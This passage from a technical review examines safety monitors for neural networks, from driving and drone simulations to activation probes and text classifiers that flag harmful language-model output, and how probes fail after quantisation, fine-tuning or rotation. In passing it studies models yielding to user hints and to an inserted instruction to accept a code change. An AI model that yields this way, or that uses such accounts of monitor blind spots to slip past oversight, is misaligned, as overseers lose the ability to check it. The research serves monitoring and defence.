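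These numbers make the monitor seem not worth using because they count a harmful answer and a wrongly refused request as equally bad. If one harmful answer does as much damage as 100 wrong refusals, the monitor prevents as much damage as 9,000 wrong refusals would do, and causes 1,000 wrong refusals. The measures require developers to state such judgements openly.

Guerin and colleagues show how much the scoring matters in a driving simulation where a pedestrian suddenly steps out from between parked cars. The monitor checked the contrast of the camera images and the consistency of the detected objects, and the car braked whenever the monitor raised an alarm. They ran 53 simulations, most of them with disturbed images. The table gives the safety gain as a share of the hazard without the monitor.

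| What the score counts | Hazard removed | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 76% | 6.5% |
| Accidents and driving time | 50% | 80% |

In the full simulation, the monitor prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%, although it seems useful and not very disruptive when judged image by image. The main reason is that the car stayed stopped after any alarm, so one false alarm ended the drive. Each simulation lasted 220 steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, only 11% of drives would reach the end.

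A false alarm can also make a system less safe. In another experiment, Guerin and colleagues studied a drone that had to choose an emergency landing site, with a monitor that could reject sites. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they scored each site separately, but only about a third when they scored the place where the drone would land, because rejecting a good site sometimes left the drone with no safe alternative. The drone then had to stop its motors and open a parachute wherever it was.

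## Whether the base network's own activations are the right evidence

Freezing the base network prevents the monitor from changing it, but the network's early layers still compute everything that a monitor of hidden layers receives, so a problem in those layers can cause errors in both. A separate checker that processes the input itself would avoid this weakness, but it would have less information about how the network produced its answer.

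### The case for an independent checker

The network computes y = Ψ(Φ(x)) and the monitor computes m(Φ(x)). Suppose x₁ shows an empty road at night and x₂ shows the same road with a pedestrian in dark clothing. If the early layers Φ retain no information about the pedestrian, then Φ(x₁) = Φ(x₂). The network gives the same output for both images, and the monitor gives both the same score, however well engineers trained it. A monitor that reads the pixels could still distinguish the images.

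In practice, different inputs seldom produce identical activations, but the activations can be too similar for a monitor to tell apart reliably. Two results described earlier come close to this. The late layers of Audi's driving network had lost almost all information about vehicles in adjacent lanes. In the runway tests, strong noise made the network wrong on most images, but the box monitor flagged only 6% of the errors.

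Such shared failures can cancel most of the benefit of a monitor. Suppose a network gets 500 of 10,000 images wrong, and there are 1,000 images on which the monitor would fail to notice an error. The monitor misses about 50 errors if the network is no more likely to be wrong on those 1,000 images than on the rest, but it misses all 500 if they include every image the network gets wrong.

Traditional safety monitors use a simple rule and evidence that doesn't come from the network. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile industrial robot that must not hit anyone. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor compares it with the robot's braking distance. Bad lighting might confuse a neural network that reads camera images, but it would not affect this comparison.

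A car in a city cannot rely on such a rule alone, because a simple laser signal cannot distinguish a pedestrian from another vehicle, and a car that stopped for every object would hardly be usable. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers usually cannot confirm an image classifier's answer with sensors and software that do not use machine learning. The realistic alternative to a tap is therefore often another trained model, which makes its own mistakes and may have learned from the same data.

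### What a tap can add

The main reply to the objection is that a monitor that reads only the input gives the same result for every network, even if the networks make different mistakes.

The activations add no information about the input, because the network computes them from the input and fixed weights, z = Φ(x). A large enough input monitor, trained on labelled examples of this network's errors, could in principle learn everything that can be learned from reading the activations. In the extreme case, it would contain its own copy of Φ. Reading the activations has a practical advantage, because Φ has already computed them and a small monitor can use the results. Only experiments can show how large this advantage is.

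In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) train a probe to predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly, using the hidden states of either that model or a different one. They divide the information in these hidden states into public and private parts. The public part consists of features that any model can extract from the question, such as its subject. The private part reflects what happens inside one particular model, such as whether it recalled a fact.

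Suppose two models both answer correctly about the capitals of large countries and make mistakes about minor medieval poets. A probe on either model could predict the other's mistakes from the subject alone. Information private to one model's activations becomes important when only one of the two can answer correctly. In experiments by Ashuach and colleagues, probes on a model's own activations and probes on another model's could perform differently on such questions. In another of their experiments, probes still worked fairly well with activations from only a description of the nouns and entities in the question. A successful probe may therefore be using mostly public information, which an independent monitor could also find.

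### Comparisons on images

The 2021 benchmark compared one monitor of each kind on a small image classifier. The input monitor reconstructed each image, the hidden-layer monitor used boxes, and the output monitor used adjusted confidence scores. The 79 test sets covered new categories, noise, severe sensor failures, changed conditions and deliberately manipulated images.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitors of hidden layers and outputs rely heavily on the base network's performance, while an input monitor can be independent of it. But the three monitors did not differ significantly overall, and their detection was about as good as guessing.

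The table shows how each monitor affected the complete system on familiar images. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for guessing and −1 for answers that are always wrong.

| System | Traffic signs | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| With input monitor | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| With hidden-layer monitor | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| With output monitor | 0.50 | 0.64 |

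All three monitors made the system worse on ordinary images because they rejected too many correct answers. Some of the input monitor's results are also hard to interpret. Its false positive rate on unaltered traffic signs was 0% in the heavy snow test and 93% in the heavy fog test, although the weather in the other images should not affect this rate. The settings or image samples probably differed between tests. The benchmark gives good reason to distrust all three monitors but is weak evidence for or against independence.

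Guerin and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in their 2022 work on safety gain and availability cost. Their two monitors used the same method to decide whether features looked unusual for the predicted category, and differed only in where those features came from. One used the third layer of an image classifier that was right on 79% of ordinary test photographs. The other used an autoencoder with the same structure up to that layer, trained to rebuild images instead of classifying them.

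The test also included photographs with altered brightness. The table shows the published results for detecting the classifier's errors, converted to true and false positive rates.

| Features | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 23% | 23% |
| Autoencoder | 57% | 45% |

Guerin and colleagues note that using the classifier's features led to a lower availability cost, which they consider reasonable because the autoencoder has no information about the classifier's predictions. Judging by the rates, however, the cost seems to have been lower simply because the monitor with classifier features raised fewer warnings. It flagged right and wrong answers equally often, as random warnings would. The autoencoder did slightly better than chance but rejected almost half of the correct answers.

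The autoencoder was much better at detecting altered brightness, probably because rebuilding an image requires information about its brightness, whereas a classifier benefits from ignoring it. If so, the classifier's early layers would be discarding information that a monitor needs. This loss would not matter if the classifier still gave the right answer, unless engineers wanted a warning about a failing camera.

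### Raw pixels with and without hidden features

A monitor can also read both the image and the activations. In a bachelor thesis from Karlsruhe, *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows*, Gasimov (2026) tested whether this helps detect attacks on traffic sign classifiers. The monitor uses a normalizing flow, a network that learns from clean examples to estimate how probable a new input is, and warns when the estimate is too low. One version received only the pixels, while the other also received activations from the classifier's first convolutional layer, resized to match the image.

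Gasimov tested six classifiers on four collections of traffic signs, using three kinds of attack. This gives 72 comparisons, 18 for each collection. The attacks could change each pixel by up to a tenth of its full range.

| Collection | Comparisons in which activations helped | Average AUROC, pixels only | Average AUROC, pixels and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (United States) | 15 of 18 | 0.973 | 0.977 |
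| DFG (Slovenia) | 15 of 18 | 0.903 | 0.951 |
| Synset (computer-generated) | 9 of 18 | 0.974 | 0.984 |
| GTSRB (Germany) | 0 of 18 | 0.994 | 0.980 |

The thesis's results are too mixed to support its conclusion that pixels alone are clearly better. Adding activations helped in 39 of the 72 comparisons, and the average improvement on the Slovenian signs was substantial. The improvement on Synset is less convincing because it comes from a single test in which the pixel monitor scored only 0.735. Without that test, the averages are 0.988 for pixels alone and 0.983 with activations. The effect of adding activations also depended heavily on the base network. For one of the six classifiers, it made detection worse in 11 of 12 comparisons.

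Tap depth had a more consistent effect. For all six classifiers, detection worsened as Gasimov moved the tap from the first layers to the last. A successful attack makes the late activations resemble those of the wrong category, so a monitor trained on normal activations from all the categories may not flag them.

Monitors that read only the output can have this problem in an extreme form. On Synset, one attack cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 98.3% to 0.02%. A monitor that used the highest softmax probability then had an AUROC of 0.19, so it usually rated attacked images as more reliable than clean ones. A monitor that measured how far the hidden features were from those seen in training reached 0.99, which shows that the hidden features still contained clear evidence of the attack.

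Adding activations made Gasimov's monitor much slower, because part of the flow's computation grows with the square of the number of values at each image position. On the LISA signs, ResNet-18 took 0.62 ms per image alone, 0.92 ms with the pixel monitor and 10.98 ms with the combined monitor. For a system with a tight deadline, the pixel monitor could be the better choice even where activations improve detection.

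The attackers in these tests did not know about the monitor, and they changed pixels across the whole image. A sticker on a real sign changes only a small area, so a pixel monitor might miss it. Gasimov suggests hidden features could be more useful against such attacks, but did not test this.

### Probes and text monitors on the same answers

For harmful answers from language models, separate text monitors have so far been more accurate than probes. In the comparison described earlier, Guan and colleagues also tested a second text monitor, a version of Qwen2.5-7B they trained on the same examples as the probes. It can be compared with the probes more fairly than Qwen3Guard, which came with its own safety training.

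The table shows results for two thresholds, which the team set to flag 1% and 5% of safe answers. Each pair of percentages gives the share of harmful answers caught and the share of safe answers flagged in the test.

| Monitor | AUROC | 1% setting | 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 89.6% / 3.9% | 98.6% / 19.0% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 73.7% / 2.5% | 95.4% / 10.4% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.971 | 92.8% / 6.8% | 96.2% / 12.2% |
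| Attention probe | 0.965 | 85.5% / 3.9% | 96.8% / 14.5% |
| Trained text monitor | 0.995 | 92.8% / 0.2% | 98.3% / 6.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% / 2.1% | 96.8% / 5.6% |

At the 1% setting, the rolling-window probe and the trained text monitor caught the same share of harmful answers, but the probe flagged 33 of the 483 safe answers and the text monitor flagged one. At the 5% setting, all four probes flagged at least twice as many safe answers as intended, while both text monitors came close to the target. Having few safe answers for setting the thresholds affected every monitor, but the probes' thresholds evidently carried over less well to new answers.

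The trained text monitor did much worse when judging answers while the model was still writing them. It caught 57.5% of the harmful answers and flagged 16.3% of the safe ones. All four probes did better on both measures. Independence from the base model therefore doesn't guarantee good results, and engineers have to test a monitor the way they intend to use it.

These experiments suit text monitors because the text of a harmful answer usually shows that it is harmful. The text may not show why a model gave an answer, or whether it would have answered differently in slightly different circumstances. Activations could have a greater advantage when a monitor has to detect these things.

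### How much depends on the original computation

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2026) tested one such case. The researchers gave language models online forum posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly. The models had to answer yes or no, and the user added a hint such as "I think the author is in the wrong". The researchers kept only examples in which the model's answer matched the hint. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

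The researchers knew the correct label because they had also run the model on each question without a hint. In a second task, the model reviewed a proposed code change. The material included an inserted instruction to accept it, and the monitor had to predict whether the model would have rejected the change without that instruction.

The monitor was more elaborate than a linear probe. After the conversation, the researchers asked the same model whether its answer would have changed, and switched on a small set of extra weights trained for this question. These weights could read the stored results of the conversation but not alter them. In a preliminary test, the team either added a random vector to the model's activations or subtracted it. The monitor learned to identify which they had done, though the text did not reveal it, so it could read information that existed only in the activations.

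The team then trained further monitors on altered versions of each conversation, always to predict what the model had done in the original. Each version changed something different:

- The paraphrased version reworded the user's text.
- The serialised version kept every word but put the whole conversation into a single user message.
- The system-prompted version kept both the words and the chat format, but began with a note that this was a replay of an earlier conversation.

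The monitor with the original activations reached an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98 on the forum stories. The table shows how much lower each altered version scored.

| Altered version | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.102 |
| Serialised | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| System-prompted | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.012 |

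The monitor with the original activations had the highest average in every case, but it led the strongest altered version by at most 0.014. For Gemma 4 12B, the two smallest differences could be due to chance. The much larger gap for paraphrased text suggests that the monitor relied heavily on the exact wording. A text monitor also has the wording, so this part of the gap is not an advantage unique to activations.

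The original activations helped more on the 13% to 17% of test examples where rewording the story changed whether the model needed the hint to reach its answer. Every monitor did worse on these examples, but the one with the original activations kept the highest average AUROC, often by a comparatively large margin. A general understanding of the story is probably not enough for these examples, because a small change in the computation can decide the answer.

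The same examples exposed a weakness in a simpler method that uses only the model's output probabilities. It assumes that a model with little confidence in the hinted answer would have answered differently without the hint. Without any training, it reached an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96 on all the forum stories together, but its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on the unstable answers than on the others.

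The original activations also helped when the monitor had to predict how a hint would affect the model before the model saw it. The team tested this only on Qwen3-14B. The result suggests that the activations can show how easily a model will change its answer, not just whether it has already changed it.

Every altered conversation went through the same model that had produced the original answer, so all the monitors benefited from that model's knowledge and habits. These small differences therefore measure the value of the original run, not the value of access to the model, and they don't show that an independent monitor would do almost as well. Oldfield and colleagues do mention other recent studies in which access to activations brought no consistent improvement over text alone.

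### Monitors that make different mistakes

A monitor with slightly lower accuracy can still be valuable if it catches what another monitor misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of harmful requests, and the system raises a warning if either of them does. For two monitors with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses.

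| Correlation ρ | Missed by both | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |

A second monitor doesn't help if it always misses the same harmful requests as the first, but overlap in their false alarms keeps the combined false alarm rate down. If each monitor flags 1% of harmless requests, together they flag 1% if the false alarms always coincide and almost 2% if they are unrelated. A fair test of two monitors must therefore hold the combined false alarm rate constant.

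In their 2026 work on Claude, Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with two text monitors of different sizes, each set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. All three scored attempts to get dangerous information. The researchers then measured the Spearman correlation between the scores, which is 1 if two monitors rank the attempts in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The two text monitors agreed more with each other than the probe did with the larger text monitor.

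All three monitors learned from the same kind of data. The probe's training labels came from another text monitor, so different labels are unlikely to explain its different mistakes. It seems more likely that the activations made other evidence easy to use. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger text monitor blocked more attacks than using either alone, and more than averaging the two text monitors. The team chose the weights for each average on the same test data, which tends to exaggerate the benefit, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the text monitor.

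Separate programs are therefore not necessarily independent. Two text monitors from the same developer, trained on the same examples, can have similar blind spots. The result shows that the probe and the text monitor make fairly different mistakes, but the original objection to taps remains because it is not evidence that the probe still works when the base model misunderstands a request.

### A tap, an independent monitor or both

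A tap alone makes the most sense when computing power is scarce, and when engineers have tested it on the failures they expect. It is also promising for detecting behaviour that leaves little trace in the text, such as giving in to a hint. It is a poor choice as the only protection against a broken camera or heavy noise, which can corrupt the activations before the monitor reads them.

An independent monitor is the natural choice when engineers cannot access the base network's activations. The results of Guan and colleagues also favour using one to judge complete answers when a service has enough computing capacity to run it. For a vehicle, the best independent evidence may come from a different sensor, even if that sensor can check only part of the network's answer. For example, a laser sensor can detect an object on a road that the network has classified as empty, although it cannot confirm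 that the object is a pedestrian.

Where a missed error could be disastrous, using both a probe and an independent monitor is safer, provided that the independent monitor receives every input. In a cascade, the text monitor receives only the inputs that the probe passes on, so it cannot correct the probe's misses even if it makes different mistakes. On a road vehicle, a simple check of image quality or distance takes little computation and can run on every image. For a language service, a large text monitor may be too expensive to run on every input.

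Such a service could still have the text monitor check a random sample of the exchanges that the probe has cleared. With a 1% sample, an attack that gets past the probe 300 times has about a 95% chance of appearing in the sample at least once. Sampling could therefore reveal a blind spot in the probe while attackers are still using it, though it would not prevent individual attacks from succeeding.

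## What happens to the monitor when the base network changes

Developers often fine-tune a network, compress it to run on less hardware, or replace it with a new release. A text monitor can usually stay in place, but each weight in a probe's score, w·z + b, was fitted to one activation in one version of the network. After an update, the tenth weight still multiplies the tenth activation, even if that activation now represents something else.

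### Same answers from different activations

Suppose a layer has two activations, and a probe has weights (1, 0) and b = 0. Its score is the first activation, and it warns if the score is above 0. An update rotates all activations by 90 degrees, which turns (p, q) into (−q, p).

| Case | Old activations | Probe's score | New activations | Same probe's score | Score with weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
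| Bad | (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 |
| Bad | (2, −1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Good | (−2, 1) | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 |
| Good | (−2, −1) | −2 | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 |

The old probe now flags one bad case and one good one, so its AUROC has fallen from 1 to 0.5. But the two classes are still as far apart as before, and a new probe with weights (0, 1) separates them perfectly.

The network's answers may not change, because the next layer's weights can undo the rotation. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing language models, uses such rotations to make the activations between a model's blocks easier to store in 4 bits. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), engineers can build most of the rotation into the neighbouring weights, so that part adds no computation when the model runs. A probe trained before the rotation would be nearly useless on such a model, and testing the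 model's answers would not reveal the problem. The repair is easy here because the engineers know the rotation Q and can replace w with Qw, whereas after fine-tuning nobody knows exactly how the activations have moved.

Smaller rotations do less harm. If the update in the example rotated the activations by only 30 degrees, the bad cases would score 1.23 and 2.23 and the good ones −2.23 and −1.23, so the probe would still classify all four correctly. A shift can be worse. Adding 3 to the first activation gives the bad cases a score of 5 and the good ones a score of 1, so the probe flags all four cases even though the AUROC is still 1.

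### Twelve kinds of update

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Evan Duan measured how often real updates damage probes. Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged to updated versions of those models. The probes were trained to recognise harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse.

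Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The other seven used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights and trains a small set of additional matrices, called an adapter. Duan trained three adapters, for general instructions, safety and privacy, and tested each one both as a separate component and merged into the weights. The seventh LoRA update, QLoRA, was a safety adapter trained on a quantised model. With six layers and five training samples for each combination, the full design had 2,880 tests. Duan completed 2,520, because three of the quantised versions did not exist for Gemma.

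| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
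| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The quantisation results are reassuring because 4-bit models are standard in deployment, according to *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026), and engineers often compute probes from other weights. But none of the five methods rotates the activations as QuaRot does, so the results do not cover that kind of compression.

Merging the adapter into the original weights made almost no difference. A separate adapter also changes the activations, even though the original weights stay the same, and the probe is just as likely to fail.

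The tasks differed as much as the updates did. The next table covers all twelve updates, with 630 tests per task.

| Task | Median AUROC before | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 | Median change in true positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% | −10.0 points |
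| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% | −11.7 points |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% | −3.3 points |

Duan suggests that personal information is a fine detail of the text, which fine-tuning can displace more easily than a broad idea such as harm. The privacy adapter also retrained the models on this kind of text. However, the safety adapter retrained the models' refusals and left the refusal probes fairly stable, so training on a behaviour does not always damage its monitor. The privacy probes also started closer to failure, since a drop of about 0.15 would take them below 0.70, compared with 0.29 for the refusal probes.

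The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC but 11.7 percentage points of detection at a strict threshold. The figures in the last column are rough because each test set had at most about 150 good cases, 1% of which is one or two prompts.

### Realigning the new activations

New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In most cases, then, the activations still contained the evidence, as in the rotation example, but the old probe was reading it along the wrong direction.

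Engineers can correct this without new labels. They run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions, which gives pairs of activation vectors, z from the old version and z′ from the new one. They then fit a matrix A that makes Az′ as close as possible to z, and apply the old probe to Az′. In the example, A rotates the activations back by 90 degrees, so (−1, 2) becomes (2, 1) again.

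Duan does not explain how to fit A. A common method is orthogonal Procrustes, which *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) defines as finding the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

‖XR − Y‖.

Here each row of X is a prompt's new activation vector, and the same row of Y is its old one. An orthogonal matrix can rotate or mirror the activations but not stretch them. A general linear map can also stretch them, but for 4,096 activations it has almost 17 million entries, so it can easily overfit a small set of prompts.

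Duan tried realignment in 216 tests. The probe needed no repair in 105, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. This criterion is fairly lenient, but the privacy probes easily met it. They had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. As a check, Duan also paired the activations of different prompts, which made the probes much worse.

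Another approach is to give the probe inputs that a rotation cannot change. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, the probe receives the angles between an input's activations and those of several hundred fixed example texts, called anchors. These angles stay the same when all the activations rotate together. After an update, engineers only need to run the anchors through the new version. These probes lost less accuracy after fine-tuning than ordinary ones, and some worked on unrelated models. They can also fail completely. A probe that predicted whether a mathematical solution would be correct had an AUROC of 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, compared with about 0.79 for a probe trained on that model.

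### Probes moved from base to distilled models

Tsatsos (2026) obtained a more encouraging result for ordinary probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. The study used four base models (models before any chat training) and two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model. The other was a distilled model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger reasoning model, R1.

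Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a collection of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that contain alarming words (for example, a question about how to kill a Python process). Tsatsos tested the probes only on kinds of prompt that were not in their training data, and also measured how far the "safety direction" had rotated in each successor. This direction runs from the average activations of the safe prompts to those of the unsafe ones.

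| Base model | AUROC on base model | On distilled model | Rotation | On chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

Simple geometry predicts that a 30-degree rotation would weaken the probe only slightly. If each class formed a round cloud of points and only the angle θ changed, the probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the distance between the classes. For 30 degrees this is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.87. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles, probably because part of the rotation lies in directions that the probe ignores. Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory because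 there were only four distilled models.

To test how much the probes detect beyond the wording, Tsatsos trained a text-only classifier on short character sequences. It reached 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes. On a second prompt collection, OR-Bench, it reached 0.640, while the probes on the base models ranged from 0.669 to 0.840. For Llama the difference was only 0.03. The old probes also kept their accuracy on the successors on OR-Bench, with changes between −0.015 and +0.053, but some of that accuracy may come from little more than recognising alarming language.

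Tsatsos and Duan agree that fine-tuned models still contain the evidence a probe needs. They differ on how often the old probe can still use it, partly because of the tasks they chose. Duan's refusal task used XSTest, as Tsatsos did, and was the most stable of Duan's four tasks. We can therefore infer little from Tsatsos's results about a probe for personal information.

The task cannot be the whole explanation. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites the study that introduced the anchored probes, in which ordinary XSTest probes lost 5.1 to 9.7 points after LoRA training on refusals. Tsatsos also selected a good layer for each probe, while Duan counted six fixed layers whether or not they suited the task. Duan updated finished chat models, and Tsatsos started with base models. No experiment has separated these factors.

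### When only the threshold fails

Even in Tsatsos's study, the probes behaved differently after the update. With an unchanged threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming-sounding OR-Bench prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

Shire and Kim examined this problem in 18 comparisons between public versions of language models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old version, then applied the same probe and threshold to the new one. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and none of the probes needed repair by Duan's criteria.

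The false positive rate rose most when Mistral-7B became a chat model, from 1.0% to 15.1%. The opposite failure, in which the probe flags too few prompts, is harder to notice because users do not complain about getting fewer false alarms. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral's chat model, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

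An update to the base network can make a monitor flag more harmless prompts without changing its AUROC. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold is 1.33 standard deviations above the new average and flags about 9%. The AUROC is unchanged because the scores of harmful prompts have risen by the same amount.

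Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new version and set a new threshold from the prompts' scores, which brought the false positive rate back to within 2% of its target. Realignment restored the rate less reliably. In the first nine comparisons, mostly of base models with their chat versions, Procrustes left six false positive rates wrong by a factor of more than 1.5, and a general linear map left all nine wrong.

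### A safer controller with a less effective monitor

Updating the base network can weaken even a monitor that does not read its activations. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a car driven by a neural network. The monitor used a separate laser sensor and conventional software, and it braked if the car was about to hit something. They kept the monitor the same while training the network further, and tested the network at five stages, with 2,400 scenarios per stage. The table compares the second stage with the fifth.

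| Traffic | Stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Share the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In heavier traffic, the later network had 26% fewer crashes than the earlier one when driving alone, but 18% more with the monitor. As the network learned to avoid some dangers, a larger share of those that remained were too difficult for the monitor. The later network must also have gotten into more situations that the monitor could not handle, since removing only easy cases would have lowered the monitor's success rate without adding crashes.

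An engineer who assumed that the monitor still worked as well as it did at stage 2 would have underestimated the crash rate at stage 5 by 39%, averaged over the four traffic levels. The simulated car was far more dangerous than any real one, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result only as proof that the effect can occur. A probe that detects a network's errors could likewise catch a smaller share of those errors after the network changes, because its true positive rate depends on which errors the network still makes. Realignment or a new threshold might not help.

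### Checking the monitor after each update

To keep the network frozen, engineers therefore have to hold fixed the weights, any adapters, the numerical precision and the way the software formats each input. Shire and Kim found that some new releases also changed the standard text placed before a user's message, which can alter the activations. A company that uses another developer's model may not control when these things change. Each update also requires renewing the safety evidence for both the network and the monitor.

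For a probe, the studies suggest the following order:

1. Run stored harmless inputs through the new version and reset the threshold if the false positive rate has moved.
2. Run labelled bad cases through it as well, since harmless inputs cannot show how many attacks or errors the probe now misses.
3. If the probe no longer separates the two groups well, try realignment, then retraining, and set the threshold again afterwards.
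4. Test the network, the monitor and the response to warnings together, as Terrosi and colleagues recommend after every change to the network.

After an update, engineers have to rebuild a box monitor's boxes. For realignment, they also have to collect activations from the old version of the network before they delete it.

A team with many probes may not be able to check them all at once. Duan trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before testing the updated version. When only 30% of the probes could be checked, ranking them by the model's predictions found up to 38 percentage points more of the large performance drops than ranking them by a simple table of past averages. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which probes to test first, not to skip the tests.
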